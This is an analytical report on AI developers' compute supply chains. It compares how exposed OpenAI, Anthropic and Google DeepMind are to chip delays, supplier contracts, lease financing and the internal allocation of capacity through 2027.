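When chips arrive late, the cloud company bears the most visible financial loss because it has already paid for land, buildings and power connections, often with borrowed money, and is not yet collecting rent. OpenAI mostly pays as capacity opens. In his estimates, Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the investment research firm Bernstein, assumes that suppliers deliver in batches and start charging for each site when it goes into operation, according to *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026).

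OpenAI's loss is computing capacity, so its researchers and users have to share fewer chips. It keeps the money it would have paid in rent, but in a tight market it may not be able to rent a replacement. Its contracts might entitle it to compensation, but the contracts and most of their cancellation terms are private.

Nvidia depends on this arrangement too. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, it said that one "AI research and deployment company" had "contributed to a meaningful amount of our revenue" by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, and Epoch AI thinks it is very likely the company Nvidia meant. Companies often disclose such dependence when a customer accounts for 10% of revenue, but Nvidia's wording doesn't show whether OpenAI reached that share. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 equalled about 13% of the more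 than 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold by then.

### What OpenAI has committed to

OpenAI's signed computing contracts totaled $730.4 billion in mid-November 2026, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026). AIStockWire is a small tracker that adds up contracts at face value, including spending caps that OpenAI may never reach. Oracle has about $300 billion of the total and Microsoft $250 billion. Bernstein puts Amazon's share at $138 billion and CoreWeave's at up to $22.4 billion, a maximum that CoreWeave is not guaranteed to receive.

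These contracts usually run five to eight years, so they don't show how much OpenAI will spend by a given date. Moerdler estimates that it will spend $614 billion by the end of 2030 if every contract stays on schedule, and that annual spending will peak at $184 billion in 2031. OpenAI's own plan is larger. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a July 2026 investor presentation, obtained by the Financial Times, put computing and infrastructure spending at about $856 billion for 2026–2030. The company had told investors about $600 billion in February, but Stan warns that the July figure may cover more kinds of spending. If the July plan and Moerdler's estimate are comparable, more than a quarter of the planned spending is not yet covered by a known cloud contract.

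OpenAI can't pay for this from its revenue, which the same presentation put at roughly $36 billion for 2026. It expected to spend $278 billion more than it takes in by the end of 2030, even with partners financing much of the construction. Either late chips or reluctant lenders can therefore leave a planned building without working accelerators.

### Chips from other designers

OpenAI's contracts look far less dependent on Nvidia than its fleet does. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 26 gigawatts in the chip deals that state a power capacity, about 14 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Nvidia accounts for 10 gigawatts, AMD for 6, and a custom chip that OpenAI is developing with Broadcom for the other 10. Some of this capacity is also included in the dollar value of the cloud contracts, because companies such as Microsoft and Oracle will house many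 of the chips. Most of the 26 gigawatts did not yet exist in July 2026.

AMD is the furthest along. Its MI455X accelerator, which can do both training and inference, began shipping in volume in the third quarter of 2026 in a rack called Helios. OpenAI had its first racks running by early November (Kovar, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, 2026). It plans to deploy Helios on a very large scale, at a faster pace through 2027 (The Straits Times, *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production*, 2026). But AMD expects about 3 gigawatts of deployments in 2027 across all customers, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have Helios racks too. Even if OpenAI got all of that, it would have only half of what it agreed to buy.

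The Broadcom agreement is larger and slower. When the companies announced it in October 2025, they planned to start installing chips in the second half of 2026 and finish all 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029, Tom's Hardware reported. OpenAI (2026) unveiled the first chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026. It is for inference only, though Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also considering its own chips for training.

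Jalapeño looks like a good chip. In tests on several openly available models, it produced more output per megawatt than Nvidia's Blackwell in almost every setting and beat the best published figures for Rubin. OpenAI supplied the numbers, and Shan and colleagues checked some of the runs in OpenAI's laboratory. The results didn't cover long tasks with many steps, which put more strain on a system and make up a growing share of real use.

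But OpenAI had only engineering samples in August. It aimed for a first deployment by the end of 2026, but SemiAnalysis expects production to increase gradually during 2027, with most of that year's output coming near the end. Microsoft, which rents computing capacity to OpenAI, is expected to buy 40% of the chips, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference*, so OpenAI may end up renting chips it designed itself.

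Jalapeño can protect training even though it only runs inference, because moving queries to it frees Nvidia chips for research. OpenAI used about half its capacity for inference in 2025. It can keep freeing Nvidia chips this way until Jalapeño handles all of its inference, and it is far from that point. Engineers also have to adapt OpenAI's models to the new chip.

Cerebras, an American company that builds processors the size of a whole wafer, was supplying OpenAI with inference capacity by June 2026. The deal is probably small by OpenAI's standards. If AIStockWire's total is complete, the deal is worth at most about $20 billion, which is what remains after subtracting the four large cloud contracts.

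Amazon's $138 billion could matter much more, depending on which chips it covers. Amazon rents out both Nvidia GPUs and its own Trainium chips, and the total doesn't separate them. Trainium capacity would give OpenAI another chip family for training or inference, while Nvidia capacity would only give it another company to rent Nvidia chips from. By May 2026 Amazon was also running OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. OpenAI can't reassign the chips used for that, just as it can't reassign Microsoft's.

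In late October, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google's Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) reported that OpenAI also intended to buy Google's TPUs. It relied on one unnamed person, who said the final terms were not yet known, and both companies declined to comment. The number of chips, the delivery date and the intended use are all unknown. That same week, Oracle became the first major cloud company outside Google to offer TPUs, according to Michael Parekh's *AI: Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI already rents data centre capacity from Oracle, so it could in principle use TPUs there.

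TSMC also makes AMD's and Broadcom's chips, so they protect OpenAI against trouble at Nvidia much better than against trouble in Taiwan. Jalapeño uses the same 3-nanometre process and HBM4 memory as Rubin. Its servers also need AMD's EPYC processors, which OpenAI chose to run alongside its first custom accelerators.

### Does OpenAI get Nvidia's chips first?

Nvidia has good reasons to keep OpenAI supplied in a shortage. OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025, and its 10-gigawatt agreement with Nvidia is its largest with any single chip designer. Nvidia is also one of OpenAI's financial backers, as The Information notes in *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google's AI Chips*, so it would lose as both a supplier and an investor if OpenAI ran short. If packaging or memory became scarcer, Nvidia's large share of both might leave OpenAI better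 supplied than a developer relying on a smaller chip designer.

OpenAI's influence as a favoured customer is weakest when Nvidia is sold out, because Nvidia could then sell every chip to someone else and would lose little in the short run without OpenAI's orders. Nvidia ships the chips to Microsoft and Oracle rather than directly to OpenAI. Both cloud providers have other customers, and Microsoft needs chips for its own AI products. OpenAI's contracts probably limit how far a provider can favour others, but no public document gives OpenAI the right to receive new chips first.

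Priority also helps little if the problem is the chip itself. A design fault in Rubin would delay everyone who had ordered it, and OpenAI would have few other chips to fall back on in 2027. If OpenAI grows from 5.5 to 12 gigawatts that year, in line with the forecasts above, and gets a third of AMD's expected 3 gigawatts, AMD would supply about 15% of the additions. Jalapeño, Cerebras and the rest might add a little more, leaving Nvidia with perhaps 80%. Halving Nvidia's deliveries for the year would then leave OpenAI 22% below its planned 12 gigawatts, if nothing replaced them. The shortfall would be 27% if Nvidia supplied all the additions, and only 10% if they had the same mix as the 26 contracted gigawatts. (These figures use power as a rough stand-in for H100e.) OpenAI has contracted for most of the diversification it needs, but very little of it arrives by the end of 2027.

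Meta and SpaceXAI also rely mainly on Nvidia, so dependence on one chip family doesn't by itself make OpenAI the most exposed of the large American developers. The debt of the companies it rents from could set it apart. The main concern is Oracle, which has about 41% of OpenAI's contract value. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, calculate that Oracle's commitments come to 9.9 times its yearly revenue. CoreWeave is a much smaller concern, with 3% of the contract value. More than half is with Microsoft and Amazon, which have large profits from other businesses.

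Investors seem to treat the fortunes of OpenAI's cloud providers as tied to OpenAI's. On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, well below the figure of about $70 billion that had been circulating. The gap came from a difference in accounting, not lost sales, but CoreWeave's shares still fell by 8% that day and Oracle's by 6%, compared with 3% for Nvidia. Other news may have contributed to these falls. But if doubts about OpenAI make it harder for its cloud providers to borrow, OpenAI could get its chips late even when factories produce them on schedule.

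In November, Oracle said its OpenAI contract was fully funded after it raised $20 billion, and that any later report to the contrary would be wrong (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). The funding covers only Oracle's current investment cycle and includes money from its own suppliers, according to *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (ServerNews, 2026). A supplier that ran into trouble could therefore leave Oracle short of both equipment and cash.

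A chip shortage would help some of the cloud companies that rent out chips, because it would raise rents and the value of the chips they have already installed. Bernstein expects specialised cloud companies with expensive debt to come under pressure once computing is plentiful again, but sees little near-term contract risk for the large ones. The danger for OpenAI is a company that has borrowed to build a data centre and is still waiting for its chips. Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, is targeting 450,000 Blackwell GPUs at its site in Abilene, Texas. That is more than 1.1 million H100e, or about two thirds of all the computing capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

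## Anthropic: three chip families rented from several suppliers

Anthropic also rents nearly all its computing capacity, but it runs its models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPU and Nvidia's GPUs. A late Nvidia chip would therefore set Anthropic back less than it would OpenAI. However, Anthropic could be more exposed to cancelled rentals, because about half of its computing spending in the third quarter of 2026 went on short-term contracts, apparently mostly with SpaceX, which owns a competing AI developer.

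Anthropic had to disclose much of this before it could sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, and its November amendments give amounts and end dates for its main computing contracts. These filings are better evidence than the leaked memos and presentations behind many of the OpenAI figures, because investors can sue a company over false statements in such filings.

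### The fleet at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 at 1.19 million H100 equivalents (H100e), based on 1.4 gigawatts of power. Amazon's Trainium2 chips accounted for about half of that power. The largest site was Project Rainier, a cluster that Amazon built in Indiana.

Counting chips gives a similar result. By the time of a new agreement with Amazon in April 2026, Anthropic was using more than one million Trainium2 chips, according to the Vietnamese news site index.vn. At 0.66 H100e each, one million chips supply 660,000 H100e, or 55% of Epoch AI's total. The share in December may have been slightly lower, since the chip count is a few months newer than that total.

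That leaves roughly 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and nobody has published a reliable split between them. Anthropic had used TPUs for several years and also rented Nvidia chips, but its largest deals for both started to deliver only in 2026. Either family could have supplied anything from a few per cent of the fleet to more than 40%. The split matters less than Anthropic's outstanding orders, because a factory stoppage affects the chips a developer is waiting for, and those orders are much better documented than the fleet.

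### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the compute commitments in the October filing at roughly $800 billion. The total had reached $900.9 billion in the 10 November amendment, according to *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). Only $70.7 billion of that total falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and about half of it falls due by the end of 2030.

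The table gives the largest commitments. Most of the amounts come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). For Google Cloud, the table uses the higher figure from the first amendment, reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The figures for Broadcom and for two specialised cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, come from Michael Parekh's summary of an earlier draft of the filing, so they may have changed.

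| Supplier | Commitment | Main chips |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | over $160 billion | TPU |
| Google and others, for delivery in 2028–2031 | $125–150 billion | TPU |
| Google Cloud | at least $121.3 billion | TPU |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | Nvidia |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | Trainium |
| Nscale and Lambda | up to $86 billion | probably Nvidia |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | Nvidia |

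TPUs account for about 54% of these commitments by value, Nvidia chips for 32% and Trainium for 14%. These shares are rough because some amounts are minimums, others are ceilings, and the cloud contracts may cover services other than accelerators. A dollar also buys less computing capacity from some suppliers than from others. Even so, Anthropic is clearly shifting from Amazon's chips towards Google's. Trainium made up about half of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 but accounts for only 14% of the commitments by value.

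The shift began in 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* announced plans for up to one million TPUs, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due that year. If all million were TPUv7s, they would supply 2.3 million H100e, nearly twice Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. Anthropic later announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom that adds several gigawatts of next-generation TPU capacity from 2027.

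If Anthropic's additions match the mix in the table, a design fault that halved TPU deliveries would reduce them by about 27%, and one that halved Nvidia deliveries would reduce them by 16%. Nvidia supplies perhaps 80% of OpenAI's additions in 2027, so the same Nvidia fault would reduce those by 40%. The 16% figure for Anthropic is too low for the next few months because the SpaceX capacity arrives sooner than most of the TPUs.

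The three big cloud contracts protect Anthropic better against late chips than against weak demand. Anthropic has to spend a minimum amount with Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it uses less capacity, and it can leave a contract only if the supplier fails to fix a serious breach. But Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays as the suppliers deliver capacity. It can also cancel Microsoft capacity that never arrives. A late shipment would therefore leave Anthropic short of chips, but it would not have to pay for the missing capacity.

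Anthropic's contract with Microsoft covers up to a gigawatt of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, according to Converge Digest. In Norway, Volta Infra is to supply Anthropic with 133 megawatts of Vera Rubin systems over six years for $10 billion, Forkast reported. That capacity is less than a tenth of the power Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Both deals add a supplier without adding a chip family, so a fault in Rubin would delay both.

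An agreement with AMD adds a fourth family. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) says the agreement depends on conditions about price, financing and capacity. Press reports have described a custom chip that Anthropic would develop with Samsung. If Samsung also manufactured the chip, it would be one of the few accelerators that need no wafers from TSMC. But a new chip takes years to reach volume production, so it would not help with a shortage in 2027.

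Other contracts may never provide the capacity Anthropic has signed for. Anthropic disclosed that about $213.8 billion of its commitments either carry termination rights or depend on something that has yet to happen, such as a supplier securing financing or a facility. For example, $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on its facility. Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to raise the financing it needs, and Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's yearly commitment to Nscale is about 23 times Nscale's revenue. Anthropic expects to pay $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by September 2027, so the risk is mainly to its capacity in later years.

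### Leasing TPU racks with borrowed money

Anthropic is also moving towards its own data centres through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the equipment inside. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company wants to depend less on cloud companies that compete with it.

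The chips are too expensive for most landlords to buy, so Anthropic and Broadcom have brought in outside lenders. Epoch AI describes how one such deal, for $34.5 billion of TPU racks, works:

1. Anthropic commits to lease the racks for five years.
2. AI XPV Platform, a special-purpose company that exists only for this transaction, borrows the $34.5 billion from investors.
3. It buys the racks with the money and leases them to Anthropic.
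4. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

Broadcom, which develops the TPU with Google, has promised to support $30 billion of the debt, which let the special-purpose company borrow at a lower interest rate. The other $4.5 billion has no such support, so its investors are more directly exposed to Anthropic.

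Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written shortly before the deal was due to close, put the total at about $36 billion. It described Broadcom's support as covering the racks' residual value, or what they would still be worth later. The support applied to the senior notes, which are repaid first. If Anthropic defaulted at the very start and the lenders recovered only 60% of the debt, or $20.7 billion, from the racks, the senior lenders would receive all of it and still be $9.3 billion short. Broadcom would lose that $9.3 billion if its support covered the gap in full, and the junior investors would lose their entire $4.5 billion.

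In an ordinary cloud rental, the cloud company would bear that loss and keep the chips. Under this lease, the racks might be hard to lease to anyone else, because far fewer companies can run their models on TPUs than on Nvidia GPUs. Google is the obvious candidate to take them. Anthropic would lose the racks in a default under either arrangement, so the lease does little to protect it. But the lease lets Anthropic get more chips, because lenders who would not finance a young company's chip purchases on its word alone will do so when Broadcom backs most of the debt.

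Late deliveries can cost both the special-purpose company and Anthropic money. If rent starts only when the racks are running, as is usual in equipment leases, the special-purpose company owes interest before it has any income, and its lenders then depend on reserves or on support from another party. Anthropic pays no rent on missing racks, but under Anthropic Direct it reserves data-centre space before it commits to chips, so it could end up paying for an empty building. When OpenAI's chips are late, Oracle or CoreWeave bears that cost.

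Broadcom carries further risk under a separate equipment lease, in which it has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes pay 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement, and each quarter's interest is added to the debt. If Anthropic deferred $1 billion of rent for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one.

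These notes would help Anthropic through a few bad quarters, since it could keep its chips without paying cash. They also give Broadcom a financial stake in Anthropic's success. Broadcom would lose sales if TPUs were late and would hold bad debt if Anthropic failed, so it has strong reasons to give Anthropic's orders high priority.

### The shortage of 2026

Anthropic ran short of capacity in early 2026 without any known failure at a supplier. Demand for its programming agent Claude Code and its office-work agent Cowork surprised the company, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Anthropic limited how much each customer could use and tightened the limits for subscribers during busy hours.

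Anthropic eased its usage limits when it got more chips. In May, it rented SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and announced the deal and the higher limits together. According to Ojha's *Anthropic's Compute Speedrun*, Claude Code's limits doubled, the cuts at peak hours ended for Pro and Max subscribers, and developers could send more requests to the Opus models.

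Having several suppliers helps when one of them delivers less than it promised, but it could not prevent this shortage, because Anthropic had ordered too little from all of them combined. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that a developer has to arrange capacity years before it knows its revenue, and that one that orders too much may be unable to pay. Anthropic therefore plans for low growth, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. If those forecasts are well calibrated, demand will exceed the plan about nine times in ten.

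Anthropic might have had more capacity for customers if it had done less research. Computing cost the company $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). OpenAI divided its capacity about evenly between the two in 2025. Anthropic's split is an estimate of costs, and not every chip in a training cluster suits inference equally well. But if capacity was divided the same way as costs, shifting a fifth of the R&D share to customers would have raised inference capacity by at least 30%.

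This gives Anthropic a larger reserve than OpenAI for keeping its products running in a supply shock, but using it would take capacity away from research. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic plans to use AI to speed up its own AI research and expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Anthropic limited customers in early 2026 while most of its spending went to R&D, which suggests that it would be reluctant to give up research capacity.

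Anthropic got through the shortage by renting short-term capacity at a high price. Its computing costs rose to $9.9 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. Of this, $5.0 billion was for short-term capacity, which Anthropic said "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its long contracts. This spending was a main cause of its $567 million operating loss, which followed a $974 million profit in the second quarter. If the short-term chips cost 50% more than the others, the premium was about $1.7 billion, and Anthropic would have made a profit without it.

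### The SpaceX contract and its 90-day exit

SpaceX and Anthropic have both described their contract to American regulators. According to SpaceX's filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a discount in the first two months. Bloomberg (2026) reports a total of nearly $45 billion. Either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

The contract then grew quickly. IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, valued it at up to $84.5 billion by late September. Anthropic's October filing valued it at up to $120.5 billion. The filing put the monthly cost at about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December.

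The new terms keep the exit clause, but neither company can use it yet. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. Under the June terms, either company could have exited by early November 2026. Under the new terms, the first agreement can't end before early April 2027, and the second can't end before the end of May. SpaceX has not named Anthropic in a regulatory filing since June, but it reported that an unnamed "Customer B" supplied 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, or $5.03 billion. Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic. The amount is almost the same as Anthropic's bill for short-term capacity in that quarter.

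Under the June contract, Anthropic could have lost about 325,000 GPUs. More than 220,000 were in Colossus 1, a mixture of H100s, H200s and GB200s, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. If the rest were all GB200s, the total was at least 485,000 H100e, or about 40% of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. The monthly price has since risen about 2.5-fold. At June's price per chip, the full contract would cover 1.2 million H100e, as much as that entire fleet, though Anthropic may get fewer because rents are rising.

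Spending gives a rough idea of the share of Anthropic's fleet at risk in spring 2027. SpaceX will be charging about $9.3 billion a quarter by then. Anthropic expects to pay about $45.8 billion on its longer-term contracts in the year to September 2027, an average of $11.5 billion a quarter. SpaceX's chips would make up 35% of the fleet if they cost 50% more than the others for the same capacity, or 29% if they cost twice as much. Losing about a third of its fleet within two months would be a worse immediate shock for Anthropic than a half-year stoppage of any one chip family.

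SpaceX has less to lose by ending its contract with Anthropic when chips are scarce. It told regulators in June that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or to its own models, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that the contract's short term had been SpaceX's idea. The contract adds to Anthropic's exposure to Nvidia. If Nvidia's next chips were late, chips already running would become more valuable, and SpaceX could end the agreements, demand more money or give the capacity to SpaceXAI, whose deliveries would also be late.

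The best reason to expect SpaceX to keep the contract is that ending it would give up a third of its revenue, and SpaceX would need another customer willing to pay as much. Anthropic may well be the one to end it. Anthropic plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its own sites open, and Cape Fear Advisors expect the SpaceX contract to be the first it drops. The clause would then help Anthropic, provided that the replacement chips arrive on time. The risk to Anthropic is greatest if the same supply shock delays those chips.

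### Suppliers that are also rivals and investors

Anthropic tells investors that it has spent years building software that assigns each job to a suitable chip and cloud company, and that this makes it less dependent on any one supplier. Events in 2026 partly support the claim. Because its models already ran on Nvidia GPUs, Anthropic could start using SpaceX's chips within weeks. A developer that used only Trainium would have had to turn them down or adapt its models first. In the exposure formula, this flexibility increases r, the part of a loss that a developer can replace.

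TSMC makes every accelerator Anthropic now uses, so a failure there could halt Claude, although Forkast describes the portfolio as designed so that no single supply-chain failure can do so. Running on several chip families also creates engineering problems, including faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in 2025.

Anthropic is franker in the legally required section on risks, where it warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop competing AI products and could "prioritize their own compute needs". They may also learn from its orders how its business is doing. Some suppliers need outside financing to buy chips, and without it, capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". The right to end a contract after a serious breach would help little in a shortage, because the customer would still need the chips.

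The suppliers' investments, however, give them a reason to keep Anthropic supplied. Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with it. A 10% fall in Anthropic's value would cost Amazon about $24 billion, which is more than two years of Anthropic's average payments. Amazon would be foolish to deprive Anthropic of chips for a small gain elsewhere. Ownership gives Amazon and Google little formal control, since they hold mainly non-voting shares or notes, and their agreements cap the stakes at 12% and 14.99% unless the investor waives the limit.

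A chip shortage could cut off some of the suppliers' funding just when Anthropic needs it. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, so late Trainium chips might delay the cash. Google has offered up to $20 billion but can defer funding tied to revenue targets, which would be harder to meet if a chip shortage kept Anthropic from serving customers. This is a minor risk for the next year. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash and investments at $131 billion in October, nearly twice what it must pay under its commitments in the twelve months from September.

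Google is in the most awkward position of Anthropic's suppliers because it rents TPUs to Anthropic and owns part of it, but also competes with it through Gemini. The TPU's share of Anthropic's supply is also growing. The racks that Anthropic leases through Broadcom give it some protection, because Google can't reassign them once they are in Anthropic's data centres. Anthropic has no such protection for TPUs that Google has yet to install in its own data centres. If TPUs ran short, Google would have to decide how to divide them between Anthropic and its own AI lab.

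## Google DeepMind: chips designed in-house and shared inside one company

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, runs mainly on TPUs that its parent company, Alphabet, designs and owns. Trouble at Nvidia would therefore affect it much less than it would affect OpenAI. But DeepMind has to share those chips with Search, YouTube and Google Cloud, whose customers include Anthropic. In 2026, some DeepMind researchers could not get the capacity they wanted.

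### Who designs and makes the TPU

Google has worked on TPUs for more than a decade. It designs the chip's architecture and writes its software. Broadcom turns the design into a layout that a factory can print, and TSMC manufactures it. The Information reported in 2025 that Google was also preparing to work with MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer. A second partner would make Google less dependent on Broadcom, but not on TSMC, which also makes MediaTek's advanced chips.

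The seventh generation, TPUv7 or Ironwood, was the newest in wide use in 2026. That April, Google unveiled two successors, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. According to TechInsights' *Google Cloud Next ’26* (2026), Google focused on keeping these chips busy rather than on peak arithmetic speed, so a count in H100e may undervalue them. The split could also make Google's fleet less flexible in a shortage, because a chip designed for inference would probably be a poor substitute for one designed for training.

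Google said in December 2024 that it had used TPUs for all of Gemini 2.0's training and inference, and it also trained Gemini 3 Pro on them. It still buys many Nvidia chips, largely because its cloud customers want them. Epoch AI estimates that Google accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025.

### How much of the fleet DeepMind uses

Google doesn't disclose DeepMind's share of its chips. Epoch AI starts from all the chips Alphabet had bought by the end of 2025, removes those not yet running, and divides the rest between Google Cloud and Google's other uses. It then estimates how much of each part DeepMind used, counting both its research and the chips that run its models for users:

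**DeepMind's share = c × a + (1 − c) × b**

Here c is Cloud's share of the running chips, a is DeepMind's share of Cloud's chips, and b is its share of the others.

| End of 2025 | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TPUs owned (H100e) | 3.73 million | 3.07–4.55 million |
| Nvidia chips owned (H100e) | 1.23 million | 0.95–1.58 million |
| Share of owned chips running | 69% | 55–88% |
| Cloud's share of running chips (c) | 50% | 45–55% |
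| DeepMind's share of Cloud's chips (a) | 35% | 20–61% |
| DeepMind's share of the others (b) | 57% | 40–81% |
| DeepMind's share of all running chips | 46% | 32–67% |

Only c is based on a direct statement. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said about half of the company's machine-learning capacity served Cloud in 2025. Some of that half still counts as DeepMind's because Cloud sells access to Gemini as well as renting out chips.

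Epoch AI estimates how much computing power business customers used for Gemini by comparing Google with Anthropic, which it believes sold more AI to businesses. Anthropic probably used less than 1 million H100 equivalents (H100e) for all its inference, so business customers' use of Gemini probably also took less than 1 million of the 1.6 to 2 million H100e that served Google Cloud.

The evidence for b comes from Alphabet's accounts, which list $16.8 billion of costs in 2025 for "Alphabet-level activities", mostly shared AI research. That is not far below the $19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development, for which it was using about 900,000 H100e at the end of 2025. TPUs cost Google less than OpenAI pays to rent Nvidia chips, so DeepMind could plausibly have had at least as much R&D capacity, which alone would be over half of Google's chips outside Cloud. But Google also needs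 accelerators for advertising, translation, maps and self-driving cars, and nobody outside the company knows how many.

SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training used roughly 40% of Google's computing capacity. If DeepMind's total share were only 46%, about 200,000 H100e would be left after training to run Gemini for all its users, including the Gemini app's 750 million monthly users. If SemiAnalysis is right, the true share is probably above 46%, though it could still be within Epoch AI's interval.

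### What in-house design protects against

The clearest benefit is a lower price. Epoch AI infers from Broadcom's disclosures that Google spent $12–13 billion on TPU chips in 2025, when its TPU fleet grew by about 2.8 million H100e. That is roughly $4,400 per H100e. In 2024, Google ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200s for about $15 billion, or nearly $15,000 per H100e. The two prices may not cover the same parts. SemiAnalysis, which also counts the cost of running the chips, finds a smaller but still large gap: a TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour than a GB200.

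In-house design also protects Google against delays at Nvidia. TPUs supplied about 78% of the capacity Google added in 2025, and Nvidia chips the other 22%. Google's total capacity grew about 3.7-fold that year. If Nvidia's deliveries halved in another year like that, Google would end the year with 8% less capacity than planned. DeepMind would lose less, because Cloud customers use many of the Nvidia chips.

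Halving TPU deliveries in the same year would be much more harmful, leaving Google 28% below plan. The TPU accounts for about as large a share of Google's growth as Nvidia is likely to account for in OpenAI's in 2027, so designing its own chip has mostly moved Google's dependence from one chip family to another. But Google decides who gets the TPUs, while OpenAI depends on Nvidia and its cloud providers to give it priority.

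Google can't decide on its own how many TPUs get made, because they need the same scarce wafers, packaging and memory as Nvidia's chips. According to one industry analyst cited by Epoch AI, a TPU shortage has already forced Google to buy large quantities of Nvidia GPUs. Buying GPUs would not help in a shortage that hit both kinds of chip.

Because Alphabet owns its fleet, it also has to pay for it in advance. In the third quarter of 2026, it invested $51.4 billion, or 121% of the cash its business generated, and sold shares and bonds worth $41.1 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). To meet its plan for the year, it has to invest another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter. Late chips could make it miss that target, since Ashkenazi has warned investors that component supply and prices affect how much Alphabet spends in a given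 period.

### Competition for chips inside Google

On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* in February 2026, Ashkenazi said she expected Cloud to receive just over half of Google's machine-learning capacity that year. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, expected capacity to remain in short supply all year because the amount Google could install in 2026 depended on its investments in earlier years.

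Researchers described the effects of sharing computing capacity inside Google to Bloomberg in May, in an article The Star carried as *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026). Andrew Dai, then at DeepMind, noticed in 2025 that Gemini couldn't tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He wanted to work on the problem but concluded that he would never get enough computing capacity for it at Google, so he left to found a company. Dai also recalled that Google paused some research projects for about three months in 2024 to make room for a large training run, which led some people to give up their work.

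At Google Brain, which merged with DeepMind in 2023, each researcher used to receive credits to spend in an internal market where the price of chips moved with demand. Researchers pooled their credits or borrowed from colleagues who were asleep or on holiday. Individual researchers still have a shared pool of chips, but it shrinks when Google trains a large model. Dai said that people who want more chips now tend to choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next Gemini.

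Most of the researchers Bloomberg named had left to start or join other companies, so they are not a neutral sample. But Google doesn't dispute the shortage. It told Bloomberg that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for giving capacity to its most important priorities, and Pichai has said that DeepMind's leading models are among them. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* points out that Google decides how to divide its hardware, though it only partly controls the supply.

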